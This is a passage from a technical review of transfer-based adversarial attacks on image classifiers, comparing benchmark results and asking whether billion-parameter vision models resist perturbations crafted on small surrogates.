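The effect could be larger for some of the held-out models. Hugging Face lists EVA02-L with 448×448-pixel inputs, while a standard ResNet-50 takes 224×224. An image crafted at the smaller size must be doubled in width and height before EVA02-L can process it, and the interpolation smooths the perturbation. Li and colleagues did not measure this separately, so part of a large model's resistance in their results may come from its input size rather than its parameters or training data.

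### The combined attack, part by part

Researchers usually test a new augmentation or momentum rule on its own. Li and colleagues instead searched through combinations of them, trying each on all ten surrogates. The best combination has the name UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, which lists its parts:

- **UN** (uniform noise) shifts every pixel value by a random amount of up to ε before the surrogate computes the gradient.
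- **DP** (dropped patches) divides the perturbation into 16 × 16 patches and removes a random half of them at each step. The remaining half must still raise the loss, so the attack cannot rely on a delicate pattern that needs every patch in place.
- **DI²** (diverse inputs) is the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues.
- **TI** (translation invariance) shifts the image by up to three pixels in each direction.
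- **PI** (pre-gradient guided momentum) computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image.

The first four parts change only the copy of the image on which the surrogate computes the gradient. Suppose a red value was 120 in the original photograph and the attack has raised it to 126. At the next step, DP happens to remove that patch's perturbation, which returns the copy's value to 120, and UN lowers it by 3. The surrogate then computes its gradient with the value at 117. If the running total is positive, the attack raises the value in the actual adversarial image from 126 to 127.

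The shifting comes from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), the source of the gradient-blurring attack in ARES-Bench. Blurring avoids computing a gradient for every shifted copy, but it relies on the surrogate's gradient hardly changing when the image moves by a few pixels. Li and colleagues found that moving the image itself worked better, and since they used only one randomly altered copy per step, this required no extra gradient computations.

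PI-FGSM comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*. It replaces the gradient at the current image with the gradient g̃ at a point a little further along the previous step's gradient:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · g̃ₜ₋₁

g̃ₜ = ∇J(x̃ₜ, y)

The running total and the step then follow the same rule as in MI-FGSM, with g̃ₜ as the gradient.

An older method, NI-FGSM, also looks ahead, but in the direction of the running total. Looking ahead helps on its own. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues fooled Inception-v4 on 44.5% of images with ordinary momentum, 51.9% with NI-FGSM and 60.2% with PI-FGSM.

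The advantage almost vanishes in the combined attack. Averaged over all ten surrogates, the targets kept 42.42% accuracy with PI, 42.45% with NI and 42.46% with ordinary momentum. The augmentations apparently provide the same benefit as the better momentum rule does on its own. Too much augmentation can also weaken the attack. Adding Admix, which mixes in part of another photograph, raised the targets' accuracy to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suggest that the altered images no longer looked enough like photographs for the surrogate's gradients to be useful.

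The benchmark's results also give reason to doubt the explanation for why VMI-FGSM, the main attack in ARES-Bench, works. Li and colleagues compared its variance correction with a simple baseline that averages the gradients over the same number of noisy copies, and the baseline reduced the targets' accuracy more. Much of VMI-FGSM's strength may therefore come from the noise and averaging, and little from the variance correction.

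### Changing the surrogate: SGM, LinBP and MoreBayesian

The combined attack uses the surrogate's gradients without modifying the surrogate. Three other methods in TA-Bench change how the surrogate produces those gradients, and each can be added to the combined attack.

The skip gradient method (SGM) uses the shortcuts in networks such as ResNet. A residual block adds the output of a few layers, f(z), to its own input z, so the signal can also pass straight through:

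zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ + f(zᵢ)

When the gradient travels back through the block, the shortcut contributes 1 and the layers contribute f′. SGM multiplies the second part by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Through two blocks, with a and b for the contributions of their layers, the gradient is multiplied by

(1 + γa)(1 + γb) = 1 + γ(a + b) + γ²ab

With γ = 0.5, a route through both sets of layers counts a quarter as much as usual, while the route along the two shortcuts keeps its full weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Skip Connections Matter* that gradients from the shortcuts transfer better. At 16/255 and with γ = 0.5, SGM raised the success rate of images made on a ResNet-50 against Inception v3 from 22.80% to 36.71%. With DenseNet-201, a surrogate with many more shortcuts, the rate rose from 36.01% to 65.48%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) reports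 that SGM greatly improves transfer in almost all cases across several model families, including transformers, which also have shortcuts.

Linear backpropagation, or LinBP, is based on an old hypothesis that adversarial images transfer because networks behave much like linear models. The usual source of non-linearity is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. During backpropagation, it blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran the network forward as normal but let the gradient through as if the later ReLUs were absent. If a unit received −0.5, for example, its output is still zero, but the gradient passed back through it now reflects how the loss would change if the unit became active.

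Guo and colleagues had first tried removing ReLUs, but this made a VGG-19 less accurate, and its gradients became less similar to those of other networks. LinBP avoids this problem because it never changes the surrogate's predictions. In a residual block, dropping the ReLU increases the share of the gradient that flows through the layers rather than the shortcut, so LinBP scales the layers' part back to its normal size. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, or just under 8/255, LinBP raised the attack's success rate against a wide ResNet from 64.32% to 91.60%.

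MoreBayesian replaces the single surrogate with a distribution of surrogates. In *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) treated each weight of a ResNet-50 as a random variable with a mean and a spread. At each step, the attack draws a new set of weights and computes the gradient on that version of the network. A weight of 0.030 might become 0.032 at one step and 0.029 at the next. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one set of weights stops working when the weights change, so the attack has to find a weakness that most versions share.

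Drawing random weights can damage a network, so the method first fine-tunes the surrogate to stay accurate when its weights move in the most damaging direction. It also uses the weights' movements during this training to estimate how much each weight should vary. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, I-FGSM had an average success rate of 43.06%. Random weights alone raised this to 57.36%, adding fine-tuning raised it to 78.98%, and adding the per-weight estimates raised it to 83.38%.

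The same paper reports that MoreBayesian with I-FGSM succeeded on 91.33% of ImageNet images at 8/255, averaged over ten convolutional targets. In TA-Bench, the same combination succeeded on only 36.60%, leaving the nine original targets at 63.40% accuracy. TA-Bench drew just one set of weights per step, which may explain part of the difference. The targets probably explain more of it, because seven of TA-Bench's nine, including transformers, are newer designs than the convolutional networks in the earlier test.

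### How far accuracy depends on the attack

The table shows average accuracy under attack at 8/255. The last column is an upper limit, derived below, on the average for the ten modern held-out targets.

| Surrogate | Attack | Nine original targets (%) | 15 held-out targets (%) | Most the ten modern targets could average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 87.79 | 89.95 | no limit |
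| ResNet-50 | Combined | 35.70 | 52.38 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Combined + SGM | 31.97 | 49.87 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Combined + MoreBayesian | 27.09 | 47.13 | 70.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Combined | 33.64 | 42.48 | 63.7 |
| Swin-B | Combined + SGM | 24.27 | 31.88 | 47.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Combined + LinBP | 18.81 | 30.81 | 46.2 |

The first two rows use the same surrogate, targets, budget and number of gradients per image, yet the share of images that fool the original targets rises from 12.21% to 64.30%. Doubling the budget matters less than this. At 16/255, I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 still left the original targets at 76.99%, far above the 35.70% left by the combined attack at half that budget. A tester who used only I-FGSM would have concluded that both groups of targets resist transferred images well. (Adversarially trained targets really do resist much better, keeping 94.17% under the combined attack.)

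The choice of surrogate matters too, especially for the held-out models. Switching from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B lowers accuracy under the combined attack by 2 points on the original targets and by 10 on the held-out ones. This agrees with ARES-Bench, where ConvNeXts were the best surrogates. Both models are public, so an attacker can use either one.

Whether a method strengthens an attack can depend on the surrogate. LinBP produced the most damaging images for the held-out targets when used with ConvNeXt-B. With EfficientNetV2-M, it raised the original targets' accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%, making the attack far weaker. Three of TA-Bench's four authors had developed LinBP, but their results give no sign that they favoured it.

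The ranking of methods also changes with the basic attack. With I-FGSM, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most effective surrogate against the nine original targets, reducing their accuracy to 47.49%, compared with 63.40% for MoreBayesian. Under the combined attack, MoreBayesian reduced accuracy to 27.09%, while the adversarially trained surrogate reduced it only to 43.00%. Input augmentation is a likely reason, since Jiang and Chen found that it can weaken attacks made on such surrogates, mostly because of resizing.

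### What the averages imply for the ten modern targets

TA-Bench gives only one average for all 15 held-out targets, so EVA-L and the others have no individual scores. The average still limits how well the modern models can have done. Call the overall average A, the average for the ten modern targets m and the average for the five conventional networks c. Then

10m + 5c = 15A, so m = 1.5A − 0.5c

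The modern targets' average score, m, is highest if the conventional ones scored zero, which gives m = 1.5A, where A is the average over all targets. Under the combined attack with a ResNet-50 surrogate, m is therefore at most 1.5 × 52.38, or 78.6%. The limit is 70.7% with MoreBayesian and 46.2% with LinBP on ConvNeXt-B. For I-FGSM, the formula gives 134.9%, which sets no limit, but even if every conventional network had scored 100%, the modern ones must have averaged at least 84.9%.

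The upper limits for ResNet-50 images are probably close to the true values, because conventional networks have very low accuracy under strong attacks. In the original MoreBayesian experiments, Li and colleagues tested versions of four of the five conventional designs. Accuracy was 2.5% for MobileNet V2, 2.0% for DenseNet-121, 5.8% for ResNeXt-101 and 14.6% for SENet-154, an average of about 6%. If the five held-out networks also averaged 6% in TA-Bench, the ten modern targets averaged about 68% under the combined attack with MoreBayesian.

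That is much better than the newer designs among the original targets did. Without VGG-19 and Inception v3, the other seven averaged at most 34.8% accuracy under the same attack (27.09 × 9/7). The large modern targets therefore probably kept about twice as much accuracy as the smaller ones when the attacker worked from a ResNet-50. Size alone may not explain the difference, because many of the large models also had more training data, larger inputs or a different architecture.

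The ten modern targets are much less resistant to attacks that use a better surrogate. With LinBP on ConvNeXt-B, they mislabelled at least 53.8% of the images on average. ConvNeXt-B is usually listed as having 88 million parameters, and most of the ten targets have at least twice that many.

Li and colleagues selected images that their targets classify correctly, but do not say whether those targets included the held-out models. If not, the held-out models may have misclassified some of the images before any attack. The weakest attack in the benchmark left the held-out targets with an average accuracy of 98.69%, so their clean errors averaged at most about 1.3 points, assuming the attack did not correct mistakes. Even if all those errors belonged to the ten modern models, they would account for about 2 points of the 53.8.

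The limits also apply only to the group as a whole. With an average of 30.81% over 15 targets, four models could have kept 100% each while the other 11 averaged less than 6%. Such a split is unlikely, but the published averages cannot rule out that EVA-L or EfficientNet-L2 resisted almost every image.

### ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B

The nine original targets do have individual scores for some attacks, and three of them, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, share an architecture but were trained differently. In the usual releases, ViT-B was pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, while DeiT-B was trained only on ImageNet-1K, with heavy augmentation to make up for the smaller dataset. BEiT-B first learned to fill in hidden patches on ImageNet-22K, then trained on that dataset's labels before ImageNet-1K. TA-Bench does not name the exact versions, so these training details are most likely correct but unconfirmed.

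All three have about 86 million parameters and classified every test image correctly before the attack. The next table gives their accuracy under two strong attacks, one with a convolutional surrogate and one with a transformer surrogate.

| Target | SGM images from ResNet-50 (%) | SGM images from ViT-B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 48.32 | – |
| DeiT-B | 47.64 | 28.76 |
| BEiT-B | 36.82 | 15.60 |

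On adversarial images generated using the ResNet-50, the error rates of ViT-B and DeiT-B differ by 0.68 percentage points, or 34 of the 5,000 images. ViT-B therefore gained no clear advantage over DeiT-B from pretraining on about ten times as many photographs. BEiT-B, which was also pretrained on the larger collection, mislabelled 541 more images than DeiT-B. It also did worse than DeiT-B on images generated using ViT-B.

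The pattern is the same for other attacks. TA-Bench includes seven versions of attacks that train a separate network to generate the perturbation in a single pass, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Under all seven, BEiT-B had the lowest accuracy of the three models, and DeiT-B, which was trained on the least data, had the highest. Under the most effective of the seven, accuracy was 86.12% for DeiT-B, 85.76% for ViT-B and 72.80% for BEiT-B.

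At this size, more data from the ImageNet collection did not by itself make a transformer harder to fool with adversarial images made on a convolutional network. The training method apparently mattered more, though the comparison cannot show which part of BEiT-B's training weakened it. The comparison also does not test web-scale data, since the extra photographs came from the same collection as the surrogate's training images.

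## Recent benchmarks and the few tests on targets near a billion parameters

Transfer attacks have become much stronger since ARES-Bench and TA-Bench came out in 2023, but researchers still test them mostly on targets with fewer than 100 million parameters. Only two published studies appear to report transfer attacks on a classifier of nearly a billion parameters. Both date from 2021 and use the same convolutional architecture.

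### Over a hundred attacks on small targets

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps, and a ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. The targets were ordinary convolutional networks, four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), and some defended models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) uses the same four transformer families and lists the versions as ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T. None of these has more than about 88 million parameters.

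Attacking several surrogates at once can improve transfer. An ensemble attack averages the surrogates' predicted probabilities or losses and follows the gradient of the average, so the perturbation has to work against all of them. With four convolutional surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), the baseline ensemble fooled ViT on 32.2% of images, PiT on 52.6% and Swin on 65.3%, more than double the rates of the momentum attack on ResNet-50 alone. However, VMI-FGSM, the main attack in ARES-Bench, fooled ViT on 31.9% of images using only ResNet-50, so a better attack on one surrogate can do nearly as well as a simple attack on four.

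Newer attacks do much better than either. The table lists the attack with the highest average success in each of Wang and colleagues' six categories, along with two baselines.

| Category | Attack | ViT (%) | PiT (%) | Swin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one surrogate | Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 14.5 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Baseline, four surrogates | Ensemble | 32.2 | 52.6 | 65.3 |
| Better gradients | MEF | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.3 |
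| Image augmentation | OPS | 90.6 | 95.3 | 96.3 |
| Different loss | BFA | 52.7 | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| Trained generator | LTP | 53.5 | 69.7 | 94.1 |
| Modified surrogate | DRA | 75.3 | 77.7 | 86.4 |
| Ensemble | MBA | 53.7 | 60.7 | 82.1 |

OPS combines many image transformations with random perturbations and averages the resulting gradients. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images in each class. MEF searches for perturbations whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, so the attack depends less on a narrow peak in the loss. BFA targets the surrogate's internal features instead of its final output, and LTP trains a separate network to produce the perturbation. MBA is the MoreBayesian method from TA-Bench.

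Under the shared conditions, every iterative attack takes ten steps, but the amount of computation differs because some attacks compute one gradient per step and others average many. Several attacks newer than VMI-FGSM performed worse than it did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

Their success rates are error rates over all images. This makes little difference for ViT, because the weakest attack produced errors on only 7.5% of images. It matters more for the adversarially trained target, which mislabelled about 40% under both I-FGSM and momentum, because most of those errors would probably have occurred without the attack.

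*Latent Transfer Attack* uses a generative model to compress an image into a shorter list of numbers, then alters those numbers instead of the pixels. Images made this way on a ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 71.3% of the time, and the average over the four transformers was 86.5%. BFA, the best earlier attack in that comparison, did 21.8 points worse on ViT-B/16. The 71.3% rate is not the highest published for a ViT, since OPS had a higher one in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

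High success rates on one set of targets may not carry over to another. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested ensemble attacks that also send a few queries to the target to refine the image. It covered 16 scenarios, with similar or dissimilar surrogates and ordinary or defended targets. Existing methods did not generalise to the harder scenarios, and the queries helped little or not at all. An attack that fools a ViT-B nine times out of ten could therefore do much worse against a very different target, possibly including a billion-parameter encoder with web-scale pretraining.

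### Did the transparency study include larger models?

The study with the most ImageNet targets is *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026). The researchers collected 98 undefended models, including 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 81 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch. Of the 81, eight served as surrogates, 68 served as targets, and five were excluded because they did not work with at least one of the nine attacks.

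The two largest classifiers in PyTorch's image library are ViT-H/14, with about 630 million parameters, and RegNetY-128GF, a convolutional network with about 645 million. Both come with weights pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. A result for either would show how well adversarial images made on ordinary ImageNet models transfer to a large, web-pretrained classifier.

Fenaux and colleagues do not list their models or give results for individual targets, so it is unclear whether they tested either of the two largest models. The library offers about 80 classifier architectures, so the original 81 models probably included both. But the researchers left out some models that caused memory problems, and these two would be the most likely to cause them.

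The published averages can't show whether the two large models resist these attacks. Each average covers 68 targets, so a single target can change it by at most about 1.5 percentage points. If both large models were included, the average would change by only 2.9 points if they went from resisting every image to mislabelling every image.

Across the whole group of targets, the attacks worked well even with a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the one in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The targets misclassified 24.22% of the 5,000 test images before any attack and an average of 57.43% under the nine attacks. Admix was the most effective, raising the error rate to 71.09%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 62% on images the targets had first classified correctly. OPS raised the error rate to 67.96%.

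The order was reversed in the larger benchmark, where OPS fooled ViT far more often than Admix did (90.6% against 32.5%). The smaller budget, the different targets and the choice of surrogates may each explain part of the reversal. Fenaux and colleagues used the surrogates named in each attack's original paper where they could.

The study's main question is whether an operator should reveal that a classifier has a defence, such as adversarial training. The next table gives the share of ImageNet images that the targets mislabelled under VNI-FGSM, which adds a look-ahead step to VMI-FGSM.

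| Surrogate | Undefended targets (%) | Defended targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

The attack works best when the surrogate and target match. If the operator announces a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. An operator who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by using an undefended model 21.53% of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks:

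0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 ≈ 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 36.07

The operator therefore gains only 0.34 points from secrecy in this case. The first column is more relevant to foundation-scale classifiers, since most of them have no adversarial training. If they behave like the undefended targets here, an attacker would do best with ordinary surrogates, which are also the easiest to get.

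### RaPA: more computation on the same surrogate

Running an attack for longer can also make it transfer better from a ResNet-50. *RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the Random Parameter Pruning Attack, which benefits more from longer runs than competing attacks do. The experiments use targeted attacks, in which the target model has to output one chosen wrong label, so the success rates are not comparable with those above.

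The method starts from the observation that a perturbation can depend on a very small part of the surrogate. Su and colleagues estimated the importance of each parameter θᵢ to an attack as

I(θᵢ) = (∂²L/∂θᵢ²) · θᵢ²

where L is the attack's loss. This approximates how much the loss would change if the parameter were set to zero. They then made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with the random resizing attack of Xie and colleagues, and removed the most important 0.5% of the network's parameters. The images' success rate on that same ResNet-50 fell from 98.2% to 16.0%. Removing the least important 0.5% made no difference. A different network has different parameters, so an image that needs a few particular ones is unlikely to transfer.

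RaPA prevents this dependence by changing the surrogate all the time:

1. Set each parameter in the surrogate's linear and normalisation layers to zero with a small probability p, which is 0.05 for ResNet-50.
2. Compute the gradient for a randomly transformed copy of the image on this pruned network.
3. Go back to the full network and repeat with new random choices, S times in all. Average the S gradients.
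4. Move the image one step according to the average gradient, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat for T steps.

The final layer of a ResNet-50 has about 2 million weights, and each pruned version is missing 5% of them, or about 100,000. If a perturbation works only when ten particular weights are all present, it fails on about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of the pruned versions, so the attack has to find a perturbation that doesn't depend on all ten.

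Su and colleagues argue that random pruning amounts to adding a penalty to the loss:

average loss over pruned networks ≈ L + (p(1 − p)/2) · Σᵢ I(θᵢ)

Minimising this loss therefore also keeps the total importance down. However, the derivation is loose because it drops a first-order term, −p · Σᵢ θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ, which shrinks with p just as the penalty does. The measurements are better evidence. On a scale where 0 means that importance is spread evenly over the parameters, RaPA scored 0.08 and seven other attacks scored between 0.12 and 0.33.

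The next table shows average success over 16 targets, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The number of gradients per image is S × T.

| Attack | 300 gradients (%) | 2,500 gradients (%) | 15,000 gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaPA | 54.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
| CFM | 59.2 | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| Admix | 39.9 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| Random resizing (RDI) | 37.5 | 41.2 | 41.6 |

RaPA gained 15.9 points from about eight times as much computation, then only 3.8 points from a further sixfold increase. With 300 gradients it was worse than CFM, which mixes features from other images into the surrogate's own. A benchmark that allowed little computation would therefore have reversed their ranking. TA-Bench used 100 gradients per image.

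The averages overstate transfer because the 16 targets include the ResNet-50 itself. On the six transformer-based targets, RaPA averaged 45.0% with 5,000 gradients, and the best competing attack averaged 33.3%. RaPA succeeded on 57.3% of images against PiT and 33.8% against ViT. It did worst, at 15.6%, against CLIP, the only one of the six with web-scale pretraining (400 million captioned images). Every image encoder in the original CLIP release, which used that dataset, has fewer than 500 million parameters.

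CLIP is still vulnerable to untargeted attacks, despite its low score on targeted ones. Su and colleagues report that CFM had an average untargeted success rate of 98.2% over the 16 target models, so the rate on CLIP must be at least 71.2%, even if the attack always succeeded on the other 15. Some of those successes may be images that CLIP misclassifies without any attack. Even so, forcing a particular wrong label on a web-pretrained model is evidently much harder than causing any error.

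The largest networks in the RaPA experiments, DINOv2-L and ConvNeXt V2-L, served only as surrogates. They have about 300 million and 198 million parameters.

### Direct tests near a billion parameters

The two studies closest to foundation scale both attack ResNet-152x4, a ResNet with 152 layers, each four times the usual width. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, report that it has 965 million parameters. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested the version from Big Transfer (BiT), a family of ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

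In the table, the rows with a budget of 16/255 are from Mahmood and colleagues. They give true success rates because both the surrogate and the target classified all 1,000 images correctly before the attack. The exact budget was 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 15.8/255. The rows with a budget of 1/255 are from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, and their success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

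| Target and its pretraining | Surrogate | Attack | Budget | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-21K | ResNet-50 | best of three | 16/255 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-21K | ResNet-152 | best of three | 16/255 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-21K | ViT-B/16 | best of three | 16/255 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/16 | best of three | 16/255 | 26.9 |
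| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-21K | BiT ResNet-50x1 | best of three | 16/255 | 24.9 |
| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-1K only | ViT-L/32, ImageNet-1K only | PGD | 1/255 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-152x4, ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/32, ImageNet-21K | PGD | 1/255 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-152x4, JFT-300M | ViT-L/32, JFT-300M | PGD | 1/255 | 0.8 |

The three attacks in the first five rows are FGSM, momentum and PGD (which is close to I-FGSM). Mahmood and colleagues ran all three for each pair of models and kept the highest rate. They describe their results as having the surrogates in the rows in one place and in the columns in another. This report puts them in the rows because only that reading fits the numbers discussed in their text.

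The ResNet-50 result comes closest to showing whether ordinary adversarial images fool very large classifiers, and about one image in four did. The smaller BiT model, ResNet-50x1, has the same kind of architecture and the same pretraining data as the large model but only about 23 million parameters. It mislabelled 55.3% of the images made on the ResNet-50, more than twice as many as the large model. Images made on ResNet-152 gave almost the same gap, 54.1% against 26.8%, so the small model's weakness doesn't seem to come from having the same number of layers as the surrogate.

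Size isn't the only factor, though. Adversarial images made with the same ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 23.8% of the time and ViT-L/16 18.8% of the time. ViT-B/16 was about as resistant as the 965-million-parameter ResNet with less than a tenth of its parameters, and ViT-L/16 was more resistant with a third of them.

The five surrogates in the table differ a lot in architecture, yet their success rates against the large model are within 3 points of each other. With 1,000 images, each rate has a sampling error of about 2.7 points either way, so the differences could be chance. Against the small BiT model, by contrast, images made with ResNet-50 succeeded much more often than those made with ViT-B/16 (55.3% against 40.8%). The large model's errors may have come mostly from the amount of noise rather than from weaknesses it shared with the surrogates. Testing it on images with random noise of the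 same strength would be a simple way to check.

The target in the last row of the table is closer to foundation scale, with nearly a billion parameters and web-scale pretraining on JFT-300M, a dataset of web images. The transfer attack lowered its accuracy only from 86.1% to 85.4%, a net loss of seven images out of 1,000. A direct attack with the same budget lowered it to 17.9%. Changing pixel values by one level was therefore enough to fool the model on most images, but the attack using the ViT-L/32 surrogate did not find the right changes.

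That result still leaves the main question open. The surrogate was not an ordinary ImageNet model, because it had also been pretrained on JFT-300M. PGD also transfers poorly without momentum or augmentation, and a real attacker could use 8 or 16 times the budget. The three datasets can't be compared on this evidence, because the net drops were only nine, six and seven images.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested a ViT-H/14, with 632 million parameters, on naturally difficult photographs. They left it out of the adversarial experiments because it takes images of a different size from the other models.

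No published study appears to report individual results for EVA-giant, ViT-g, DINOv2-g, ConvNeXt-XXLarge or InternImage-H against adversarial images made on ResNet-50, ViT-B or similar ImageNet models. The same appears to be true of ViT-H, though the transparency study may include it in its averages.

### What the gap means for claims about foundation-scale models

The 24.4% for ResNet-152x4 comes from weak attacks, so it is a minimum. It shows that a model of nearly a billion parameters can be fooled, but not how often OPS or another recent attack would succeed. OPS may or may not improve on momentum as much against such a model as it does against an ordinary ViT.

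The only evidence that foundation-scale classifiers resist adversarial images made on ordinary surrogates comes from weak attacks against one convolutional network. There is no direct evidence that recent attacks fool these classifiers as easily as they fool a ViT-B. The best available substitutes are the models of about 300 million parameters in TA-Bench, but they are well short of foundation scale.

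The missing experiment would take little compute, because the gradients are computed only on the small surrogate and the large target only has to classify the images. The weights of EVA-giant and DINOv2-g are public, so a team could make 1,000 adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-B, using both an old attack and a recent one, and then test them on each large model and smaller models from the same family. The 2021 tests left out ViT-H/14 because its input size differed, but resizing the images would be enough to include such models.

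## A 36-model study with training sets of up to 22 billion images

Zimmerli and colleagues tested models that the transfer benchmarks leave out, including CLIP ViT-H/14, DINOv2-g, SigLIP 2 and PaliGemma, a Google model that takes an image and text and produces text. Their attacks are black-box, meaning that the attacker does not use the target's weights. The attacks, such as covering each image with a mask or adding noise, also compute nothing from a surrogate or any other model, so the results bear on transfer attacks only indirectly.

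### Six ways of altering an image

The attacks fall into six categories:

- **Random colour changes** alter the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
- **Circle masks** lay a half-transparent pattern over the image at four opacities.
- **Polygon masks** do the same with a grid of nested polygons, in seven variants.
- **Object manipulations** cut out the object and put it on a black or noisy background.
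- **Corruptions** add noise, blur, weather or digital effects at five severities (ImageNet-C).
- **Style shifts** replace photographs with paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same kinds of object (ImageNet-R).

The overall attack success rate is the mean of the six category averages, so the two kinds of mask make up a third of the score. (One summary table in the paper leaves out the style shifts, which gives DINOv2-g 8.7% instead of 10.3%. The figures here include all six categories.)

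None of these attacks has a perturbation budget. A mask with an opacity of 128 out of 255 replaces about half of each covered pixel's value. If the mask's red value is 255, a pixel's red value of 120 becomes about 188. That is a change of 68 levels, while the transfer benchmarks allow 8 or 16. Six volunteers, choosing among ten classes, still correctly labelled 93.3% of images under one of the strongest polygon masks at this opacity.

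Resistance to visible changes does not guarantee resistance to transferred images. In this study, attacks succeeded less often against BEiT-B (28.6%) than against ViT-B/16 (37.2%). In TA-Bench, however, BEiT-B mislabelled more of the images made on a ResNet-50 than ViT-B/16 did. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but ARES-Bench found a similar mismatch when extra pretraining made Swin better on difficult photographs but weaker under direct attack.

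The same mask tended to be the most damaging for every model in a family, so an attacker could choose a mask by trying several on a small public model and then use it against the others, which resembles a transfer attack. The most opaque circle mask fooled DINOv2-S on 95.0% of images but DINOv2-g on only 26.6%. However, the mask wasn't computed from DINOv2-S's gradients, so this doesn't show that DINOv2-g would resist images made using those gradients.

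### Only one image encoder has a billion parameters

Of the study's largest models, only DINOv2-g has a billion parameters in its image encoder. The parameter counts for CLIP ViT-H/14 and SigLIP 2 SO400M include their text encoders. The study lists 2,920 million parameters for PaliGemma, which normally combines a 400-million-parameter SigLIP image encoder with a much larger language model. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a linear layer on PaliGemma's frozen features but do not say which part of the model produced them.

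Counting the text encoder can make two similar image models look very different in size. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which pairs each image encoder with a text encoder of the same size. Tschannen and colleagues kept this architecture for SigLIP 2 but gave it a multilingual vocabulary of 256,000 entries. At 768 numbers per entry, the Base model's vocabulary accounts for 197 million of the 375 million parameters listed in the study. The original SigLIP Base model has the same image encoder design but is listed at 203 million parameters.

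### What the fits predict

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) first to the number of training images and then to the number of parameters:

ASR = −3.16 log₁₀(images) + 55.53

ASR = −13.39 log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18

Ten times as many images therefore go with a success rate 3.16 points lower, and ten times as many parameters with one 13.39 points lower. A third fit uses both:

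ASR = −0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters) + 137.67

ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters and 1.2 million training images, so the joint fit gives

137.67 − 0.46 × 6.08 − 12.53 × 7.41 ≈ 42.0%

For DINOv2-g, with 1,140 million parameters and 142 million images, it gives

137.67 − 0.46 × 8.15 − 12.53 × 9.06 ≈ 20.4%

The measured rates were 47.5% and 10.3%. The next table compares predictions and measurements for these and six other models, using the sizes listed in the study.

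| Model | Parameters in the fit (millions) | Images in the fit (millions) | Predicted ASR (%) | Measured ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 1.2 | 42.0 | 47.5 |
| ViT-MAE | 112 | 1.2 | 34.0 | 65.8 |
| BEiT v2-B, with ImageNet-21K | 86 | 14 | 35.0 | 20.1 |
| Swin V2-L | 198 | 14 | 30.4 | 16.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 | 5,000 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 1,136 | 22,000 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
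| DINOv2-g | 1,140 | 142 | 20.4 | 10.3 |
| PaliGemma | 2,920 | 22,256 | 14.3 | 32.0 |

The joint fit predicts a gap of 21.6 points between ResNet-50 and DINOv2-g, with all but one of those points due to size. The measured gap is 37.2 points. Attacks fooled PaliGemma, the largest model with the most data, more than twice as often as predicted.

### Why the data coefficient nearly disappears

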